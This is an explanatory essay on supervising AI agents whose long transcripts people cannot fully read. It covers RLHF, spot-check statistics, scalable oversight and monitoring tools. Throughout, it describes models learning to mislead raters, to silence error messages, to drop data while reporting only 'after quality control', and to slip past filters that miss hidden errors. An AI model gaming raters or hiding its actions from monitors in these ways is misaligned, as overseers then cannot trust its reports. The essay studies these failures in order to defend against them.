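# Overseeing AI systems whose work people can no longer read

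## How people supervise language models today

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. It has learned from an enormous body of existing writing which fragment is likely to come next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Many models can now also run code, search databases and send messages through software tools that developers connect to them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls any AI system with such tools an agent.

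People who build and use language models have to evaluate a model's work and correct the model when the work is poor. They mostly do this by reading what the model wrote and did, training it towards answers that people prefer, and testing samples of its behaviour on the assumption that the rest is similar. Each method needs someone who can tell good work from bad by looking at it.

### One task from start to finish

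Suppose a biologist gives an agent a table of gene activity in forty tissue samples, half from animals that received a drug, and asks which genes the drug affects.

The model receives this as one stretch of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual layout: a system message with the developer's standing instructions, then the user's request, then a marker after which the model's output begins. Before acting, the model writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Here it might plan to check the quality of the samples, pick a statistical test, and correct for the false positives that arise by chance when testing thousands of genes. It then makes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, in this case a few lines of code. Software outside the model runs the code and adds the output to the conversation. The model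 reasons about that output and makes another call. After perhaps sixty rounds, it writes a report listing 212 genes, with a chart and a paragraph on method.

A trajectory is the full sequence of a model's reasoning, actions and tool results. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. A transcript is a trajectory's written record, which a person or another model can read.

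Suppose that in round 14 the model dropped three samples because they looked unlike the others. The transcript contains the line of code that removes them, and the chain of thought beside it may contain the reason, but the report may say only "after quality control". In that case, a biologist can notice the removal only by reading the transcript as far as round 14, and she must know enough about the experiment to ask whether those samples were faulty or were the interesting ones. Even the transcript doesn't show the numerical computation inside the model that produced the text. The chain of thought is part of the model's output, and it may leave out whatever drove the decision.

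### Reading and sampling

Some of this reading happens while the model works. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action before it goes ahead. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic thinks users shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't measure how closely users were watching, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

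Nobody can read everything that a widely used model produces, so developers also rely on spot checks. They try a set of test requests before release, or read a sample of transcripts afterwards, and use the results to judge how the model behaves in general. Spot checks are good at catching common faults but often miss rare ones. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random transcripts has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 transcripts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes careful human oversight as probably good enough to prevent harm in the average case but not in rare failures.

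The remedy it describes is to hand much of the checking to a cheaper AI system, and developers are quickly adopting this approach. The cheaper system scores outputs during training and monitors them once the model is in use. In both roles it acts as a judge, meaning any person or model that decides whether an output is good. A cheap judge makes more mistakes than careful oversight does and is usually weaker than the model it checks.

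Measuring how good a judge is requires ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on an output, known independently of the judge. This is hard to get for difficult tasks. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) explained that a useful test of oversight needs real tasks that people can't evaluate unaided, and also the right answers to them. He recommended a method that he credited to a colleague. An experimenter plants a flaw in a real answer, and so knows the right verdict, then shows a reviewer either the original or the flawed version and counts how often the reviewer finds the flaw.

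### Training on human preferences

Reading and sampling only show people what a model does, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes it. RLHF relies on people being able to say which of two answers they like better, even though they often can't write down what makes an answer good.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the approach on Atari video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. The clips were short enough for contractors to watch everything they were comparing. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the system playing the game or controlling the robot trained on those predictions. Thirty minutes to five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks, with people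 giving feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

Lambert sets out the version that became standard for language models, with figures from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022:

1. Developers train the raw model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt and people choose between them. The developers use these comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number predicting how well people would like it.
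3. The first model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

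Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

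Training adjusts the reward model r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen answer 3 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.05, and if it scores the rejected answer 3 higher, the penalty is about 3.05. The penalty depends on which answer people chose, not on which is correct, so the reward model learns to favor correct answers only to the extent that people chose them.

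The third step maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer to it from π, the model in training. E stands for the average over prompts and answers, so the first term is the expected reward. The second term penalizes π for moving away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and large when π favours answers that π_ref would almost never give.

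The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. Lambert derives the ideal solution, in which the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If the starting model produces two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the trained model should write the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 55 times as often when β is 0.25. Developers keep the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model that trains too hard against it ends up producing text that scores well but doesn't help people.

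In the standard setup, a single score covers the entire answer. This is reasonable for a paragraph, but the biologist's agent would get only one score for sixty rounds of work, including round 14.

### Automatic grading, and what people still decide

RLHF is now one stage of training among several. A newer one is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert and his coworkers named in late 2024 in their work on an open model called Tülu 3. The reward comes from checking the result, such as by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running a program against a set of tests. Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts for this stage. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, which made the method famous, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the time used for the underlying model's initial training. As of 2026, according to Lambert, a single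 experiment on how such training scales can take between 10,000 and 100,000 hours of processor time. Some recent recipes train separate specialist models, each with heavy reinforcement learning in its own field, and then merge their skills into one model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra draws on more than ten such specialists.

Developers still use preference training alongside automatic grading, mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to test objectively. R1's final training stage combined automatic grading of reasoning problems with reward models trained on preferences.

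Automatic grading still depends on human judgement, even though people no longer grade each answer themselves. To train a model on analyses like the biologist's, a developer might simulate a dataset in which the affected genes are known and reward the model for finding them. Somebody has to decide how realistic the simulation is, how many wrong genes to tolerate, which tools the model may use, and whether to penalise it for dropping samples without saying so. The grader then applies those decisions thousands of times, and if nobody thought about dropped samples, the training won't discourage dropping them.

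People get involved again at the end, when they compare the rising training score with separate tests and read some of the work behind it. These checks are needed because reinforcement learning is good at finding outputs that satisfy a checker without serving the checker's purpose. For tasks with no clear test, developers can have another model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that prompt. Training then depends on a judge again, and developers have to decide how far to trust it.

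### Scalable oversight

Research on this problem began with the fact that people lack the time to check everything a system does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight", using an office-cleaning robot as an example. Ideally, the robot would aim for whatever would please a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot can pass that check by pushing the mess under a rug. The proposal was to let the system see the true but slow verdict on a small fraction of its attempts and learn which quick checks predict it. The reward model of 2017 does much the same thing, using some hundreds or thousands of human comparisons to provide feedback for a whole training run.

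Three 2018 proposals addressed work that people would struggle to judge even with hours to spare. Christiano and colleagues suggested building answers to hard questions from easier parts that a person and several copies of a model can handle together. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested having two models argue before a human judge. Leike and colleagues suggested training models on evaluation tasks that people can check, then using those models to help people evaluate harder ones.

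The term has carried both meanings since. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines scalable oversight as effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth, keeping the original emphasis on cost. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the inherent difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 podcast interview with Filan, Leike described the term more practically, as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) emphasizes tasks too complex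 for people to understand and verify directly.

"Scalable oversight" now usually refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the model is more capable than its supervisor. This is a harder problem than a shortage of reviewing time, which a company can meet by hiring more reviewers. Hiring does little if none of the reviewers could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Leike expected RLHF to start failing at this point, because the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise as AI improves.

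### How long agents work without a person

Agents are also harder to supervise when they work for longer without stopping. Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

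These figures come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, and the measurements stop in early 2026. Duration is also a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and an agent that splits a job among several subagents does more work per minute. Anthropic mentions systems of several agents that run for hours, and we can learn very little about a long research run from a 45-second median.

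METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, instead measures how long a task would take a human if a given model succeeds at it half the time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since passed. The two numbers aren't comparable, because METR's test involves no human interaction and its five hours describe how difficult the task is, not how long the model runs. But METR's number may be more informative for a reviewer, because a model can finish in minutes what would take a specialist an afternoon, leaving the reviewer with an afternoon's worth of decisions to check.

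Human involvement already falls as the work gets harder. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether customers review the work afterwards. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

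## Why reading and human preferences are expected to fail on harder work

Critics expect reading, spot checks and preference training to stop working as tasks get harder. They also expect the failure to be hard to notice, because the people who would have to notice it can no longer judge the work.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that researchers are still doing alignment, or getting models to act as intended, "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. They rely on this to create training examples, review transcripts and measure progress. Once models act in ways that people don't understand, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that researchers "can't look at and don't fully trust".

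Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, and he hopes to leave the hard part to AI systems that do research people can still follow. His optimism rests partly on automated auditing, in which one model probes another for bad behaviour and a third grades what happens. By that measure, models released late in 2025 behaved much better than those released in the spring. But he calls the hard part unsolved and reports little progress on difficult fuzzy tasks, which have no crisp test, such as judging whether a research idea is good. Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on these tasks for much of 2025, and Leike says his team doesn't really know why the work achieved so little.

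### Four ways that reading can fail

Sometimes there are too many transcripts for people to read, even if each one is short and clear. Leike reports that Claude already does most of the transcript reading in his team's research.

A single transcript can also be too long. If sixty rounds of a biology analysis take an hour to read carefully, 6,000 rounds take a hundred hours. A hundred people could split the reading, but one might see the agent drop three samples in round 14, another might see a surprisingly clean result in round 5,000, and neither would have a reason to connect the two.

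The content can be beyond the reader's expertise. If the agent invents a new statistical method, the biologist may understand every line of code and still not know whether the method is valid.

Finally, the text can misdescribe what the model did or why. It may use vague phrases like "after quality control" or give a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. This could mislead even an expert with unlimited time and only one short transcript to read.

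A long research run can have all of these problems at once, and they make each other worse.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose one run in 20,000 is seriously bad, say because the agent made up a measurement. A reviewer reads 1,000 runs at random. The chance that all of them are fine is

(1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.95

so she misses every case about 95% of the time. If the agent completes a million runs a month, about 50 of them are seriously bad, and her sample will usually look spotless. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one bad run, she would have to read about 60,000. At an hour each, that is thirty years of full-time work.

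Targeted sampling can do far better than random sampling. Suppose one run in 20,000 is bad, and a program flags 1% of all runs, including half of the bad ones. One flagged run in 400 is then bad, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 flagged runs has only an 8% chance of seeing no bad ones.

A filter helps only if whoever designed it knew what to flag. A search for deleted files finds only faults that involve deleted files. If the flag is unrelated to the fault, flagged runs are as likely to be bad as any others, and the chance of missing every bad run goes back to 95%. A filter can even do worse than random sampling. One that picks out runs with many errors in their logs will pass over an agent whose fault is that it hides errors.

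These figures also depend on the reviewer recognising every bad run she reads. If she recognises only 30% of them, her chance of finding no bad runs in the flagged sample rises from 8% to 47%.

### What happens when raters prefer the flawed report

In a spot check, a missed flaw stays where it was. In preference training, it becomes part of what the model learns to produce.

Take two reports on the same data. One is sound, and the other is more polished but has a serious flaw. A rater spots the flaw with probability d and then prefers the sound report. If she misses it, she prefers the polished one. She therefore chooses the flawed report with probability 1 − d, and a reward model that fits her choices under the Bradley–Terry formula has to satisfy

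σ(r(flawed) − r(sound)) = 1 − d

Solving for the reward gap gives

r(flawed) − r(sound) = ln((1 − d) / d)

If the next stage of training reaches its ideal solution, it multiplies the odds of the flawed report over the sound one by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table uses β = 0.1.

| Chance of spotting the flaw (d) | Reward gap in favour of the flawed report | Effect of training on its odds |
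|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.39 | divides them by about 1,000,000 |
| 0.6 | −0.41 | divides them by about 58 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.45 | +0.20 | multiplies them by about 7 |
| 0.3 | +0.85 | multiplies them by about 4,800 |

Training makes the flaw rarer when d is above 0.5 and more common when d is below 0.5. In both directions, the effect is larger than the raters' accuracy would suggest. At d = 0.3, a model that initially wrote the flawed version 1% of the time would end up writing it about 98% of the time. A stronger penalty reduces the effect, and with β = 1 the same comparisons would multiply the odds of the flawed version by only 2.3.

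The example depends on the assumption that a rater who misses the flaw always picks the flawed report. If she chose at random instead, the flawed report would win at most half of the comparisons, and training would never favour it. So the argument holds only if flawed work looks better than sound work. This often seems plausible, since dropping awkward samples gives cleaner charts and a firmer conclusion.

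Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general version for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's false belief. Under light training, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. That happens when raters prefer agreement on average, measured by the log-odds of their choices rather than the percentages. Log-odds become very large in lopsided comparisons, so if agreement narrowly wins most comparisons but loses a few almost every time, those few can outweigh the rest. Raters who miss subtle errors can therefore still keep sycophancy from rising if they reliably catch terrible ones. Under heavy training, however, a handful of bad answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy.

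Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated new replies and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The reward models therefore scored the corrections higher on most prompts, but these were trivia questions whose answers a rater could look up.

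### Do trained models mislead real people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human raters and two open models that were small by 2024 standards. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Raters didn't know whether a model had produced the work before or after RLHF.

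The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest available tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

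| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the work after RLHF, although it was little or no more correct. In the first setting, they would have done better by guessing. They were trying just as hard, since they used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

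Before RLHF, the model often defended wrong answers with arguments that contradicted themselves. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model like this could be fooled too.

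This evidence is weaker than it first looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The model in training usually saw only a fragment of it, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these fragments didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right.

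Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-preference setting with a newer model, full passages and a chance to reason before answering. This time, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They saw no reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task.

They blame the original result on text missing from the passages, but one of their own runs complicates this explanation. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the newer model or the new prompt was enough to remove the reward hacking they were looking for. They also reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the prompts were cut short and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense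 code, but they didn't retrain that model.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said they limited the reward models' information on purpose, since real evaluators often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues add that the published paper doesn't mention this. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The remaining result is narrower, that a model learned to mislead hurried people when its reward could hardly depend on the truth. Those conditions are strange for a reading test but fairly normal for a long agent run, where the person comparing two reports probably hasn't looked at the data.

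A model's work can become harder to judge even when training doesn't reward human approval. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model was trained only to solve school mathematics problems correctly. As training went on, people with a 45-second limit got worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. However, Wen and colleagues found that models trained on true correctness misled raters far less often when the models were wrong. Both findings could be true if training for correctness makes solutions harder to follow without making errors more persuasive, though neither experiment tested that.

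### When the flaw is out of sight

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. In their model a trajectory has a true value G, but the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file. She forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced that log, and compares logs by their expected value under her belief:

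P(o preferred to o′) = σ(k · (E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

Here k measures how consistently she picks the option that looks better to her. The reward model uses these choices to learn how good each trajectory looks, and reinforcement learning then finds whatever looks best.

In the simplest example, an agent installs software and can silence error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the rater values a visible failure at −1, a hidden failure at −3 and skipping the step at 0. A log with no mention of the step could mean that the agent skipped it, or that the step failed and the agent hid the error. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of hiding, she values the silent log at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. This is higher than the −1 for a visible failure, so the agent learns to silence errors. Showing the error would score higher only if she put the chance of hiding above one in three.

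Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making the rater overestimate it. A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, which they call overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to stop her from underestimating it. For instance, it might print a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

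Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must happen whenever the behaviour RLHF scores highest isn't truly the best and the truly best behaviour doesn't get RLHF's highest score. The proof assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same observation, and that RLHF gets unlimited comparisons from a rater whose choices follow the formula. They consider the second assumption generous to people. Their experiments are toy problems with a simulated rater, so they confirm how the mechanism works but don't show how common it is in real products.

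A partial fix is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater could see. In four toy cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this produced the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But the developer has to know what the rater believes about everything she didn't see, and even that may not be enough. For example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent silenced error messages, so no number of comparisons will reveal how much she objects to the silencing.

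For the biologist reading "after quality control", d is close to zero. More training in biology won't raise it much, because she needs to see round 14.

### Which limits belong to the method

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the weaknesses of RLHF into two groups, tractable and fundamental. Better practice could fix the tractable ones, but overcoming the fundamental ones would require a method other than RLHF. According to the survey, the distinction between the two groups is not sharp.

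The survey classes mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable. It also classes partial observability as tractable, which looks optimistic given the later results of Lang and colleagues. Showing the rater everything would solve the problem, but a long run has thousands of rounds, and the survey points out that a shortage of time or attention can have the same effect as missing information.

The survey classes people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as a fundamental problem. It cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators had unlimited time to check model-written summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors. Summaries are much easier to check than research, which suggests that even on ordinary material, expertise and time don't guarantee that people will catch most errors. The survey also classes people's susceptibility to being misled as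 fundamental, because a trained model can exploit any difference between what people approve of and what is good.

Long tasks face another limit that the survey classes as fundamental. Developers have finite budgets for feedback, and good feedback costs more on long conversations, so they have to trade quality against length. According to the survey, RLHF can therefore be expected to work less well on long conversations.

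These failures are also hard to detect, because developers usually test a reward model by training a model on it and asking people to rate the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the test tends to repeat the errors of the training. Raters who share a blind spot will miss the same flaw however many samples they read. The spot-check arithmetic above does not account for this, because it treats missed cases as chance.

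### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this sort in a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

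The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

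Here the final check had the same flaw as the training, since both measured whether users liked the answers. But none of those conversations was too long or difficult to understand. People who spent time with the model did sense a problem, and OpenAI concluded that it should give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing. If anything, the episode supports relying more on reading than on ratings, at least where people can still read the work.

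The GPT‑4o episode may also be weak evidence about hired raters. Chandna and colleagues consider training on users' feedback importantly different from training on annotators' feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That is probably a better signal than an instant thumbs-up, but it still measures approval.

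*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On one of the study's benchmarks, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

### Can people get better at spotting flaws?

More time, more expertise or better help could raise d above 0.3. Raters only need to be right more often than not about the flaws that matter. A rater with a d of 0.6 still misses the flaw 40% of the time, but training on her choices makes the flawed report 58 times less likely relative to the sound one, instead of 4,800 times more likely as it does when d is 0.3.

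More time alone would help in some cases. The raters in the question-answering study had three minutes, while the official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. People could answer these questions, so the study is evidence more about rushed judgments than about work that nobody understands.

Leike said in 2024 that hired raters could usually tell whether an answer from ChatGPT or Claude was good. He expected this to stop being true, because at some point there is no one more expert to hire, and many questions have no outcome that anyone can test.

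AI help was unproven at the time. Leike described a model that OpenAI had trained to point out bugs in programs. It missed fewer bugs than the ordinary ChatGPT model, but people who used its criticisms to judge programs improved too little to rule out chance. He hoped a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

Training also changes which flaws raters face, so a high average d can be misleading. Suppose 90% of the flawed reports contain slips that raters catch 90% of the time, and the other 10% contain sampling errors that they catch 20% of the time. The average d is 0.83. If the reward model can tell the two kinds of report apart, training with β = 0.1 cuts the odds of a slip by a factor of more than 3 billion and raises the odds of a sampling error about a millionfold. Nearly all the flaws left in the trained model's reports are then sampling errors, which raters catch only 20% of the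 time.

Leike recommends testing reviewers by planting flaws in the work, but the results depend on which flaws the experimenter plants, and he warns that natural-looking ones are difficult to make. If most of the planted flaws are slips, reviewers will score well and the developer won't find out about the sampling errors.

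## The view that people can keep up with better tools for reading and testing

Some researchers think that long transcripts are hard to check mostly because there is so much to read. On this view, developers can build tools that help a biologist find a fault she would recognise if she saw it.

Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. He added that some transcripts were long and complex enough for a model's help to be useful, but only because the model being reviewed was "doing a lot of stuff".

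As long as people can read a model's transcripts and tell whether it behaved badly, developers can get ground truth. They can change the training and then have a person check again. Hubinger thinks this is why the misbehaviour found so far has been easy to deal with. Models put their bad reasoning directly in the chain of thought, and researchers could invent scenarios that brought the behaviour out.

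But Hubinger is optimistic only about today's models. Like Leike, he thinks people will eventually be unable to follow what models do, and he also expects later models to be better at hiding bad behaviour. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he calls overseeing systems smarter than people the crucial problem and says nobody has yet seen how our systems will handle it.

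### What careful reading would cost

RLHF normally uses tens of thousands of comparisons, and nobody is likely to pay experts to read that many long runs. However, a model that has already had plenty of preference training on short tasks may need very little on long ones. If 1,000 samples were enough, a $2,000,000 budget would allow $2,000 per sample, or about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. A hundred skilled employees, each spending five days per sample, would finish all 1,000 in fifty working days.

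Developers could also train a reward model on hundreds of thousands of quick judgements, then use the 1,000 careful ones to train an extra component that predicts how far off the quick judgements are. If hurried raters keep choosing reports with cleaner charts, the component could learn to correct for that.

Ten hours is generous for a sixty-round analysis but not for a very long run. At an hour per sixty rounds, an expert could compare two 300-round runs in that time, but comparing two 6,000-round runs would take her 200 hours and cost $40,000. The whole budget would then buy fifty comparisons. The figure of 1,000 samples is also a guess, and it depends on how well training on short tasks carries over to long ones. The argument is much stronger if tools can reduce the reading.

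### Searching thousands of transcripts

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, searches a large collection of transcripts for a behaviour described in ordinary language. Suppose the biologist wants to find every run in which the agent dropped samples without telling the user. This description is too loose to search with, so the first step is to turn it into a rubric. The rubric must specify, for example, whether "after quality control" counts as telling the user, and whether to include runs in which the agent dropped a sample and later put it back.

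Once she has settled questions like these, a language model applies the rubric to each transcript and returns the ones that match. She reads the matches, corrects the rubric where it went wrong and searches again. The amount she has to read now depends on the number of matches rather than the number of transcripts.

The search finds only what she described, so a rubric about dropped samples will miss agents that tried six statistical tests and reported the most impressive result.

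She also has to read transcripts the search didn't flag, to estimate how many cases it missed. Suppose the search flags 300 of 10,000 runs, and she reads a random 300 of the other 9,700 and finds no dropped samples. She can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs contain the fault, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, but that could still be nearly a hundred runs.

A broader rubric, such as "the agent made a choice that the user would want to check", would cover more kinds of fault but leave much more to the judgement of the model doing the search.

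### Tracing decisions back to the evidence

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models on this broader kind of search. A monitor, a model that checks another model's work, had to pick out decisions the user should verify and cite the evidence for them. The tests used three sets of 100 software examples.

For one set, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from task documents, and the monitor had to notice program behavior that the documents no longer specified. For another, they made 500 changes to programs, such as scoring answers by similar meaning instead of exact match. These changes contradicted the documents, but the programs still passed every existing test. The third set came from real sessions with coding agents. Each record stopped before the user objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor had to identify the decision that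 drew the objection.

The researchers' method, called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, reorganises the record before the monitor reads it:

1. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, divides the record into pieces and labels each one with an identifier and its original location.
2. The software groups the pieces that belong to one activity. In an agent's session, these are the user's demand, the agent's action and the response.
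3. It collects related activities under a shared task and links the tasks that depend on each other.
4. The monitor reads the result and cites the pieces that support each warning.

Summaries often leave out details, and the citations help readers find them. If the phrase "after quality control" linked to round 14, the biologist could go straight to the code that removed the samples.

The table compares monitors that read the original material with the same monitors using the graph. Scores run from 0 to 1.

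| Monitor | Real sessions: cited at least one correct piece of evidence | Changed programs: located the altered code | Changed programs: explained the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.27 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
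| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.14 → 0.16 |

The graph helped monitors find altered code much more than it helped them understand that code. It also beat RepoGraph, an existing tool for retrieving related code, in most comparisons. But even the best monitors cited no correct evidence in 39% of the real sessions.

Monitors did worse on longer records. Across three monitors, the average share of real sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. The graph raised the share in the longest third by about 11 percentage points. The real sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), so even the long ones were probably short compared with several days of research.

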